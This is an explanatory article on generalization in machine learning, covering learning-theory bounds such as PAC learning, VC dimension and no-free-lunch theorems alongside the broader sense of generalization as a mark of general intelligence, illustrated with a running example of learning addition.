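# Generalization in statistical learning and generalization as a measure of general intelligence

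## What it means for an AI system to generalize

Generalization is applying what was learned from particular cases to new ones. The word has two established uses in artificial intelligence (AI). In machine learning, the branch of AI where programs learn from examples, a program generalizes if it does about as well on new examples from the same source as on the ones it learned from. In debates about general intelligence, a system generalizes if it can handle situations and tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for. Researchers easily switch between the two uses, and much of the disagreement over what AI systems can do arises because people mean different things by the word.

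### An example: learning to add

Suppose a learner has to pick up addition from examples alone. There are 900 three-digit numbers and therefore 810,000 ordered pairs of them. The learner receives 10,000 of these pairs, a random selection of a little over one per cent, each with its correct sum. It then takes three tests. In the three-digit test it must add other pairs of three-digit numbers. In the six-digit test the numbers are twice as long. In the notation test somebody has invented a new way of writing sums, and the learner gets three worked examples:

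821 ∘ 763 → 594

574 ∘ 862 → 347

609 ∘ 783 → 3921

It then has to complete 542 ∘ 871. (The notation puts the units first, so the top line stands for 128 + 367 = 495. The right completion is 324.)

The crudest learner is a lookup table, which stores the 10,000 pairs with their sums and so answers every one of them correctly. It fails all three tests because it has no entry for any other three-digit pair, any six-digit pair or anything in the new notation. The chapter *Generalization* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares a learner that memorizes in this way to a student who has memorized the answers to past exams and may freeze at a new question.

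A cleverer learner could treat addition as filling in a grid with 900 rows and 900 columns. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, point out that an addition table has a very regular structure (in linear algebra, it is a matrix of rank 2), which lets a learner work out many entries from a few. Any three corners of a rectangle in the grid fix the fourth. Given 128 + 367 = 495, 128 + 200 = 328 and 500 + 367 = 867, the entry for 500 + 200 has to be 328 + 867 − 495, which is 700. With 10,000 random entries, each number appears about eleven times in each position, and repeating this step will very probably fill the whole grid. The learner then gets full marks on the three-digit test without ever looking at a digit. It uses only which entries share a row or a column, so it would do just as well if the rows and columns were labelled with the names of cities.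 The grid has no row for a six-digit number, so the learner fails on those sums, as the lookup table does.

Real networks evidently learn something between filling in a grid and the method children learn at school. Lee and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. The network got a little over 85 per cent of new pairs right when the sums were written in the ordinary way, and nearly all of them when it wrote the units digit of each answer first. When the researchers removed 500 numbers from the training data altogether, the network could still add them, which it could not have done by filling in a grid. But when trained only on one-digit and three-digit sums, it could add neither two-digit nor four-digit numbers.

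Other networks do generalize to longer numbers. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) describes transformers that trained on sums of up to 40 digits and then added 100-digit numbers with over 98 per cent accuracy. Their success depended heavily on the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, built a network that repeatedly applies one small rule at every position in the number. After training on 16-digit sums, it added million-digit numbers without error. A network with a perfect score on sums of the training length may therefore fail on sums one digit longer or succeed on sums of a million digits.

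Testing whether a system can use an unfamiliar notation is different from testing whether it can add. A pocket calculator adds six-digit numbers without error but cannot use a notation it was not built to handle.

### The vocabulary of training and testing

A *model* is a rule that assigns an output to every input, here a sum to every pair. A learning algorithm selects the model using the *training set* (the 10,000 pairs and their sums). A *test set* contains other examples that the algorithm did not use. A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an output is. The simplest loss for addition is 0 for a correct sum and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss over a set is the share of wrong answers. Training mostly means adjusting the model until its average loss on the training set is small.

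A separate test set is necessary because the algorithm chose the model for its fit to the training set, so the training score overestimates how well the model will do on new data. The overestimate is extreme for a lookup table, which only stores the training examples. The test set gives a fair estimate only as long as developers don't use it to make decisions about the model. If they try fifty models and keep the one with the best test score, that score is an overestimate too.

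The *distribution* is the process that produces the examples, treated as a probability law. In the running example, all 810,000 pairs are equally likely to be drawn. The *i.i.d. assumption* (for "independent and identically distributed") is that every training and test example comes from one fixed distribution and that no draw affects another. For addition the assumption is easy to satisfy, because the experimenter draws the examples. The three-digit test still departs from it slightly by excluding the training pairs, which a fair draw would hit about once in 81 tries. With photographs, patients or questions to a chatbot, nobody controls the process. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call the assumption a substantial one about the uniformity of nature. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of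 Generalization*, go further and hold that nobody can verify it even in principle.

A *task* is what the model has to do, defined by a kind of input, a kind of output and a standard for a correct answer. The boundaries between tasks are not always clear. Six-digit addition is arguably the same task with different inputs, while the notation test looks more like a new task.

*Pretraining* is training on a large, general body of data, often text, before the system starts on the task at hand. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tests small language models that were trained on arithmetic without zero and then given problems that required it. The models struggled to arrive at zero, but prior training on language helped. Pretraining also complicates the running example. A large language model has probably seen many sums, including six-digit ones, before it is given the 10,000 pairs, so it is no longer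 clear which of the tests contain anything new to it.

The notation test calls for *learning from examples in a prompt*. The prompt is the text a user gives to a trained model, and the model has to pick up the pattern from that text without changing its internal settings. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of learning in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained small transformers on long lists of facts from finite groups, which are small algebraic systems with one operation. They reshuffled the meanings of the symbols for every list, so a model could work out what a symbol meant only from the facts in that list. The models became nearly perfect at completing new facts, even for some groups left out of the training data. However, they had practised on a great many lists of the same form, which is much more preparation than three lines of an unfamiliar notation provide.

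### Two questions under one word

Statistical generalization concerns how well a system's performance on its training examples predicts its performance on new examples of the same kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the stock phrase "what you see is what you get" for cases where the two are close. The gap between the two scores is what matters, and statistical learning theory gives conditions under which it will be small.

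A model can have almost no gap between its training and test scores and still be useless. For example, the most common sum of two three-digit numbers is 1,099, which is correct for 900 of the 810,000 pairs. A model that always answers 1,099 is therefore right about once in 900 tries on both the training set and the test set. In the strict sense it generalizes very well, because its test score is very close to its training score. People who say that a model "generalizes" usually mean that its scores are also good.

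Broad generalization answers a different question: how well does a system cope with things that nobody prepared it for? Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, an influential proposal for defining and testing machine intelligence, describes generalization informally as "the ability to handle situations (or tasks) that differ from previously encountered situations". The paper also passes on an older formula that goes back to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in which the aim of the field is machines that do tasks they "have not been prepared for beforehand". (Chollet keeps the phrase "broad generalization" for one level on a finer scale. Here it covers everything beyond fresh samples from a known distribution.)

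Whether a test measures generalization depends on how the system was prepared for it. Suppose the learner's developer adds several thousand six-digit sums to the training set. The score on the six-digit test will probably go up, but six-digit sums are now familiar, so a good score is no longer evidence of how the learner handles unfamiliar situations. The same is true if a programmer anticipates the test and writes the rule for carrying into the system by hand. Chollet therefore separates situations that are new to the system from situations that are also new to its developers, and notes that the generalization error of learning theory concerns only what is new to the system.

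Statistical generalization can be measured by comparing a system's scores on training and test data drawn from the same distribution. For broad generalization, scores mean little unless we also know what the system's training data contained, what its makers built in, and what they expected it to face.

### Mistakes in both directions

It is a common mistake to treat an AI system's high test score as a sign of intelligence, though the same inference is usually sound for people. A child who correctly adds 200 pairs of three-digit numbers can very likely add six-digit numbers too, because children get that good by learning the method. Chollet gives the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have used a general capacity to learn, but a chess program can play as well without that capacity. The grid-filling learner can likewise score well in arithmetic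 without it.

A machine can also have one skill but lack another that usually goes with it in people. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that leading language models of 2025, working without a calculator or code, became less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer, even though such systems were winning medals at international mathematics competitions in the same period. Hardt (2025) reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that critics of AI testing think test-set scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons between humans and machines. The scores are still useful when the test matches the intended use, as when someone who needs only three-digit sums relies on a test of three-digit sums.

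Conversely, a network that adds three-digit numbers perfectly but fails on six-digit ones does not show that learning theory is wrong. The theory's results say that, under certain conditions, the training score is a good guide to the test score if the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A distribution of three-digit pairs never produces a six-digit pair, so these results don't apply. For the same reason, Wei's million-digit sums do not confirm the theory. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer et al., 2024) notes that the formal theories deal with i.i.d. data and that there are no guarantees for the general case outside that setting.

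Loose use of the term "out-of-distribution" hides this limit. Raginsky and Recht complain that people use it to explain whatever happened. When a model does badly on unfamiliar data, people say it overfitted, meaning that it fit its training examples too closely. When it does well, they say it is capable of transfer. Because the label is applied to both outcomes, it can't be used to predict either one.

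A system can perform well without a theoretical guarantee that it will. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that human intelligence and its surroundings keep changing in such a way that the data a system meets in use never match its training data, and that a small training error therefore guarantees nothing about later performance. If the premise about changing data is true, the conclusion about guarantees follows, but an argument that machines must fail needs a further reason. Learning theory did not guarantee that Wei's network would get any sums beyond 16 digits right, yet it did.

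In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) accept that learning theory establishes good performance on average and near the training distribution, but object that makers of general-purpose systems want something else. These makers cannot know the distribution of the inputs that users will bring. For a rule like addition, where every well-formed question has a correct answer, it is reasonable to ask a system to answer every such question correctly. György and colleagues write that, in practice, developers test a system on a growing list of benchmarks, find a weak spot, add data that covers it and train again, but that good results on any fixed list do not guarantee good results on the next benchmark.

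## Generalization in statistical learning theory

The theorems of statistical learning theory relate a training score to performance on new examples from the same distribution. Some are more than fifty years old, and the main ones hold for any distribution.

### Risk, empirical risk and the gap

Let h be a model, z an example (an input with its correct answer) and ℓ(h, z) the loss, again 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. D is the distribution, S is a training set of m examples z₁, …, zₘ from D, and H is the *hypothesis class*, the set of models the learner can choose from. The theory then works with four quantities:

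- The *risk* of h is its expected loss on a new example: L(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)], with z drawn from D.
- The *empirical risk* of h is its average loss on the training set: Lₛ(h) = (ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₘ)) / m.
- The *generalization gap* of h is L(h) − Lₛ(h).
- The *excess risk* of h is L(h) − L(h*), where h* is the model in H with the lowest risk.

With this loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh example. A learner can compute Lₛ(h) but not L(h), because D is unknown.

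The model that always answers 1,099 has a risk of 899/900 and, as before, almost no gap. The lookup table has an empirical risk of 0, but a fresh draw is not among its stored pairs 80 times in 81, so its risk and its gap are both about 0.988. The two models are about equally bad at addition, but only the constant model's failure is visible in its training score.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, splits the risk of a trained model into the approximation error, which is the lowest risk available in H, and the estimation error, which is the excess risk above that. If H contains only constant answers, the learner will have almost no estimation error but will still be wrong nearly always. If H contains every function from pairs to numbers, it includes both true addition and the lookup table, which have equally perfect training scores.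 Restricting H guards against lookup tables but may exclude the right answer. The restriction is an *inductive bias*, the general name for whatever makes a learner prefer one model over another that fits the data equally well.

Risk is also an average, so a model can have low risk and still fail on every input of a rare kind. A model that adds perfectly except when the first number is 100 has a risk of only 1/900, although it gets every such sum wrong.

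### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out to define precisely what a machine can learn without being programmed with the answer, as computability theory had defined what a machine can calculate. In the current textbook definition, a class H is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable if there is a learning algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that, given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose risk is at most ε. The same algorithm and function must work for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, any distribution of inputs, and any labelling of the inputs that some model in H gets entirely right.

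"Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. In general, δ cannot be zero because a random sample may be uninformative (the same pair drawn repeatedly, for example), and ε cannot be zero because even a representative sample leaves out fine detail. *Agnostic* PAC learning relaxes the definition for the usual case in which no model in H is perfect. It requires the algorithm to come within ε of the best risk in H, so the guarantee is on excess risk.

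The number of examples may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. Valiant uses marbles to illustrate how this seemingly strict requirement can be met. An urn holds ten kinds of marble in unknown proportions, and somebody draws marbles until the unseen kinds make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. Until then, each draw has at least a 1 per cent chance of producing a new kind, which can happen only ten times. By Valiant's formula, fewer than 3,000 draws are enough with probability above 99 per cent, whatever the proportions. A rare kind is hard to find, but missing it hardly matters in the test because the test draws from the same urn, where that kind is just as rare.

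Valiant's original definition also required the algorithm to finish in a feasible number of steps, which the textbook version does not. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct it from examples, even examples they choose themselves. Valiant argued that if such ciphers exist, some easily computed functions are not learnable under his definition. The bounds below concern the number of examples, not computing time.

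### The bound for a finite class

Suppose H contains 2²⁰ (1,048,576) models, the number that twenty yes-or-no choices can specify. The learner picks the model with the lowest empirical risk, a method called *empirical risk minimization*. How many examples does the learner need for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05?

The easy case is the one where some model in H is never wrong. The learner will then end up with a model that has a perfect training score, and the only danger is a bad model that looks perfect by luck. A model with risk above 0.05 gets a random example right with probability below 0.95. It gets 338 independent examples right with probability below 0.95³³⁸, or about 1 in 34 million. But there may be a million bad models, and each has its own chance of being lucky. The *union bound* deals with this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.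 A million chances of 1 in 34 million add up to about 0.03, which is within the permitted 0.05. In general, since (1 − ε)ᵐ is at most e^(−εm), the learner succeeds if

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε,

where |H| is the number of models and ln the natural logarithm. Here that is 16.86/0.05, or 338 after rounding up.

If no model is perfect, the learner has to compare imperfect scores, and the question becomes how far an empirical risk can stray from the risk. The tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality. Take m independent random quantities, the i-th of which always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let T be their sum. In the two-sided form stated in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*,

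P(|T − E[T]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

For one particular model h, let the random quantities be its losses on the m training examples. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the sum in the denominator is m. T is m times the empirical risk, and E[T] is m times the risk. Putting t = mε gives

P(|Lₛ(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

This is valid only for a model that somebody named before drawing the examples. The learner's final choice is not such a model, because the learner picked it for its low loss on these very examples. The way round the problem is to ask for something stronger, namely that the empirical risk is close to the risk for all models in H at once. The final choice is then covered, whichever it is. By the union bound, the probability that at least one model in H is off by ε or more is at most 2|H|e^(−2mε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

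m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

With the same numbers as before, this is 17.55/0.005, or 3,511 examples. With that many, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all one million models have training scores within 5 points of their true scores. This property is called *uniform convergence*.

It also limits the excess risk to 2ε. Let ĥ be the model in H with the lowest empirical risk. Its risk is at most Lₛ(ĥ) + ε. Since Lₛ(ĥ) is no higher than Lₛ(h*), which is at most L(h*) + ε, the risk of ĥ is at most L(h*) + 2ε. So 3,511 examples guarantee a model within 10 points of the best in H. Getting within 5 points requires every score to be accurate to within 2.5 points, which takes 14,042 examples.

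In these formulas, the number of examples needed depends more on the accuracy required than on the size of the class. Halving ε quadruples the number of examples, while doubling the class adds only 139 to the 3,511. For the class of all computer programs exactly 1,000 bits long, the same calculation gives about 139,000 examples, a modest data set. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a class of this kind to show that the number of examples doesn't reflect the computation needed to learn from them. Finding the best program by exhaustive search would mean trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

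### Testing a finished model

A much simpler guarantee is available to anyone who can spare some data for a test set. The model is fixed before it meets these n held-out examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to its average loss on them and there is no need for a union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the held-out score differs from the risk by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points either way. A model that gets 92 per cent of those examples right therefore has a true accuracy between roughly 90.6 and 93.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The margin doesn't depend on the model's type or size, the training method or the training data.

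A held-out score can be measured only after training, and it doesn't explain why that particular outcome was good or bad. Bounds on a hypothesis class let a developer calculate beforehand how many examples will be enough for any outcome of training.

Developers who compare several models on the same held-out set need the union bound again, with the number of models in place of |H|. For 10,000 examples, the margin grows from 1.4 points for one model to just under 2 for fifty and about 3 for a million. The margin therefore grows slowly with the number of models, provided that the list of models was complete before anyone looked at a score. If developers design each new model in response to the last result, the formula no longer applies, because it would have to count all the models they might have tried, and those they did try are only a fraction of these.

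### Infinite classes and VC dimension

The finite-class bound is useless when the class is infinite, even if the class is easy to learn. *Threshold* rules on a line, which label every number below some cut-off a "yes" and the rest "no", are among the easiest to learn. But there are infinitely many cut-offs, so ln|H| is infinite.

*On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) bounds the error of an infinite class by counting the distinct patterns of answers its models can produce on a sample. Cut-offs, for example, produce only m + 1 patterns on m points, because the answers depend only on how many points lie below the cut-off. The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If some model's empirical risk is far from its risk, then its scores on the two samples are probably far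 apart too. Both scores depend only on the 2m points in the two samples, where the class can produce only finitely many patterns, so a union bound over those patterns is enough. The probability that at least one model in the class has an empirical risk more than ε away from its risk is at most 4g(2m)e^(−ε²m/8), where g(2m) is the largest number of patterns the class can produce on 2m points.

Whether the bound shrinks to zero then depends on how fast g grows. A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible pattern of yes and no on them. Its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Thresholds shatter any single point, since the cut-off can go on either side of it. They can't shatter two, because no cut-off gives "no" for the smaller number and "yes" for the larger. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, while that of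 intervals on a line is 2 and that of upright rectangles in the plane is 4. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either g(m) equals 2ᵐ for every m, or it is limited by some fixed power of m. In the second case, the exponential factor outweighs the growth of g and the bound shrinks to zero.

It is tempting to read VC dimension as the number of adjustable parameters, which it equals for thresholds, intervals and rectangles. The sine classifier shows why that is wrong. It has one parameter, θ, and answers "yes" to x if sin(θx) is positive. Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose the answers should be yes, no, yes. Then θ = 101π works: the three products are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive. For any other pattern, start from θ = π and add 10π, 100π or 1,000π for each of the three points, in that order, that should get a "no". The recipe extends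 to as many points as one likes, so the VC dimension is infinite. In effect θ is a lookup table, with one decimal digit for each stored answer. (On a computer that keeps θ in 64 bits there are at most 2⁶⁴ such classifiers, and they can shatter no more than 64 points.)

For yes-or-no classification, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in 1989. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David summarize why infinite VC dimension rules out learning: "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." For a class of finite VC dimension d, the number of examples needed in the agnostic case is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors.

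The constant factors can be very large. For thresholds with ε = δ = 0.05, the 1971 formula requires about 51,000 examples, whereas a direct argument shows that 74 are enough if some cut-off is perfect. The 1971 formula guarantees uniform convergence without that assumption, but much of the difference comes from looseness in a formula that must hold for every class and every distribution.

*Rademacher complexity* reduces the slack by looking at the data actually in hand. Toss a fair coin for each training example to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the model in H whose losses line up best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity R is the average result over all coin tosses:

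R = (1/m) · E[max over h in H of (σ₁ℓ(h, z₁) + … + σₘℓ(h, zₘ))].

The Rademacher complexity R measures how well the class H can fit pure noise. A class with a single model has R = 0, because the random signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample has R = 1/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H has a generalization gap of at most 2R + 4√(2 ln(4/δ)/m). When R = 1/2, this bound exceeds 1, so it rules out no possible value of the gap.

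### No free lunch

All these guarantees start from a restricted class, and *no-free-lunch theorems* show that no algorithm can do without such a restriction. The version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook covers binary classification. For any learning algorithm and any training set size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which some function has zero risk, but with probability at least 1/7 the algorithm returns a model with risk of at least 1/8.

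The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs and all 2²ᵐ ways of labelling them. A training set of m examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be grouped into pairs that differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair give the algorithm the same training data, so it predicts the same label for that input, and the prediction is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the algorithm is therefore wrong half the time on unseen inputs. These make up at least half of all the inputs, so its average risk is at least 1/4. Some labelling must therefore give an expected risk of at least 1/4, which requires the risk to be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

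*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains an older version, by David Wolpert, with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner who has tasted six kinds must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possibilities for those two, and any prediction is entirely right under one of them, half right under two and entirely wrong under one. If all four possibilities count equally, every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on the untasted kinds. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, would be no better on average than choosing the method that does worst.

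Wolpert's result counts errors only on inputs outside the training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defends this choice by arguing that the ability to reproduce the training set is typically of no interest and can mislead. The result also counts all labellings equally, which is more contentious. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object, as others had before them, that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, because past examples carry no information about new ones. Wolpert replied that anyone who relies on an algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify the equal weights, and they seem right, because the equivalence claim depends on those weights. The textbook version holds without them: every algorithm that takes only data as input fails on some problem where another algorithm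 would succeed.

The no-free-lunch theorem is a real limit on general learners, but a narrower one than people often think. It rules out an algorithm with a guarantee that holds for every distribution at a fixed sample size, but not one that can learn anything given enough data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that even the lookup table can get its risk as low as one likes with enough data, provided the possible inputs can be put in a finite or infinite list. This is consistent with the theorem because the amount of data the lookup table needs depends on the distribution, whereas the theorem fixes the sample size before the bad distribution is chosen.

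The theorem also does not rule out an algorithm that does well on every problem with some structure, because nearly all labellings are patternless. Fewer than 2²ᵐ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than 2m − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2²ᵐ labellings has a *description length* (the length of the shortest program that produces it) more than ten bits below the maximum. An average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue on such grounds for a universal bias towards compressible problems, and give an algorithm that performs well on all of them under what they consider reasonable assumptions. This is still an inductive bias, though a very broad one, and whether it suits the problems people care about is an empirical question that no theorem of this kind can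 answer.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that an ordinary method such as empirical risk minimization takes two inputs, the data and a model class H, and that its guarantee is relative to H. It is provably better than picking the model with the highest empirical risk, for any H of finite VC dimension. The choice of H needs its own justification, from knowledge of the problem.

### What the guarantees assume

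The most important assumption is that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Without it, the bounds above don't apply to the test, as with the six-digit sums. Some other bounds still apply if one can measure how much the distributions differ. If the training examples are independent but each comes from its own distribution, the bound for the case with a perfect model still holds for the average of those distributions. Training on a mixture of sources therefore gives a guarantee for the mixture, though not for each source.

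Independence matters just as much and is easier to overlook, because the size of a dataset doesn't show whether its examples are independent. Suppose the 10,000 held-out examples are 100 photographs of each of 100 patients, and the model tends to be either right on all of a patient's photographs or wrong on all of them. In the extreme case, there are only 100 independent results, and the margin grows from 1.4 points to 13.6. Likewise, if the examples are whole tasks, a thousand questions about one task count as only one example.

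The developer must choose the class H before seeing the data. A developer who sees that the training set resembles a parabola and then declares H to be the parabolas has chosen from a much larger class, and |H| or the VC dimension should reflect everything the developer might have chosen after seeing the data. Similarly, the examples in a held-out set must play no part in making the model. If they leaked into the training data, a lookup table can score 100 per cent on them, and the 1.4 points are meaningless.

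Some assumptions can fail with less serious consequences. If no model in H is perfect, the theory guarantees low excess risk rather than low risk, and this requires more examples. If losses range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same absolute accuracy requires a hundred times as many examples. If the loss has no upper limit, Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound, because a rare but very large loss may never appear in the sample. If training fails to find the model with the lowest empirical risk, as often happens when the search is hard, the bound on excess risk no longer holds. The bound on the gap between empirical and true risk still holds, because uniform convergence covers every model in the class.

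Finally, the sample has to be large compared with the richness of the class. When it isn't, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't show whether the gap is large or small. The classical formulas give such bounds for today's very large networks.

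## Why very large networks generalize to data of the same kind

Modern image and language networks have millions or billions of parameters, yet they predict well on new data from the distribution they trained on, although the classical formulas can't guarantee it. Experiments from 2016 showed that the size of the hypothesis class explains little of this success.

### Networks that can memorize anything

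Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten categories. One network, with 1,649,402 parameters, correctly classified every training image and 85.75 per cent of the test images when trained on the true labels. The researchers then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It again matched every training label, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training on the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network matched 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels.

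The usual explanation for generalization was *regularization*, meaning any device that discourages complicated models, such as a penalty on large parameter values. But the network reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy without any of the explicit regularizers under study, and adding two of them raised it only to 89.05 per cent. Regularization helps, but it can't be the main reason the network generalizes.

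A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples cannot explain these results. Such a bound must hold for every distribution, including one with random labels, where the training error is 0 and the risk is 0.9, so it has to allow a gap of 0.9. Both runs used the same network and the same number of images, so the bound allows the same gap for the network trained on true labels, whose measured gap was about 0.14. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. The finite-class formula gives an even looser bound. At 32 bits per parameter, the class contains 2 to the power of 52.8 million models, and the formula allows a gap of 19, although no gap can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take 7.3 billion images.

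Training can also fit random labels perfectly, which counts against the idea that it reaches only a small part of this class. Training on real photographs might still always end in some small set of good models for which uniform convergence holds. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives examples where this also fails. The examples use networks and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the training loss. Even when the set includes only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with test error below some small ε, uniform convergence gives an upper bound no better than 1 − ε on the gap between training and test error.

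If every classifier in the set has a risk below ε, a gap of nearly 1 means that some classifier gets almost the whole training sample wrong. So for samples too common to ignore, gradient descent would have produced, from other data, a classifier that is right about nearly all new examples but wrong about nearly all of that sample. The learner never picks this classifier when trained on that sample, but uniform convergence has to cover it. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence may still work if gradient descent runs with explicit regularization.

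Sterkenburg and colleagues give a shorter argument for noisy data. Suppose 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, so even the best possible model errs 10 per cent of the time. A network that fits its training set perfectly then has a gap of at least 10 points between its training error and its error on new data, however many examples it trains on. Therefore, no valid bound on this gap can shrink to zero as the data grow.

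### Double descent

The classical picture also suggests that test error should fall and then rise as models get larger, because a model that is too flexible fits the noise. In many experiments the error then falls a second time, a pattern that Belkin and colleagues named *double descent*. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows this pattern in ResNet18 networks, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the training labels deliberately made wrong. The test error peaks at the size where a network can barely fit its training set, and it falls again for larger networks.

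Linear regression shows why error can peak when a model has about as many parameters as examples, and fall when it has far more. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) keeps the number of parameters fixed and varies the number of examples. Suppose there are 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If several solutions fit equally well, the learner takes the one with the smallest coefficients. By the standard formulas for least squares, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is 0.51 with 500 examples, 0.19 with 900, 1.11 with 990 and 0.01 with 2,000. Near 1,000 examples, there is hardly any choice of solution, and fitting the noise exactly requires very large coefficients. With far fewer examples, many solutions fit, and the learner can choose one with fairly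 small coefficients. The noise averages out when there are far more examples than parameters.

Double descent is therefore a real effect, but whether it appears depends on how one measures a network's complexity and how one trains the network. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the curve appears when one measures complexity by the number of parameters, which may be a poor measure for networks. Researchers no longer expect double descent when training stops early, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

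### Bounds based on description length

The union bound behind the finite-class formula gives each model an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. But the shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, assign each model h a weight P(h) such that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of P(h)δ. This weighting is called the *prior*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the risk of one fixed model exceeds its empirical risk by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives a separate margin for each model. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

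L(h) ≤ Lₛ(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

This is again a finite-class bound when the weights are equal. Unequal weights allow a class of any size, even an infinite one, as long as its models can be listed. The bound then depends on the weight of the model that training selects.

The weights can come from a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A model with a codeword of b bits can have the weight 2⁻ᵇ, and the weights sum to at most 1. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69b, so the penalty depends on the model's compressed size. As Wilson (2025) describes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, one can train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress it, and put the file size into the formula (with a small addition to mark where the file ends).

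The formula distinguishes between the two networks of the random-label experiment. Anyone who has the images and a network that reproduces their random labels can recover the labels. Nearly every list of 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits to write down, so the network can't be compressed much below that size. The penalty is then 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on true labels may compress much further, but the requirement is severe. For a margin of 10 points with 50,000 images, the network must fit into about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes.

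*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from one model to a probability distribution Q over models, from which one draws a model at random for each prediction. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state for losses between 0 and 1, the average risk under Q is at most the average empirical risk plus

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q, and measures how much Q differs from the prior P. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)). If a wide range of parameter settings works equally well, Q can spread over all of them, and the penalty falls because Q need not specify one setting exactly.

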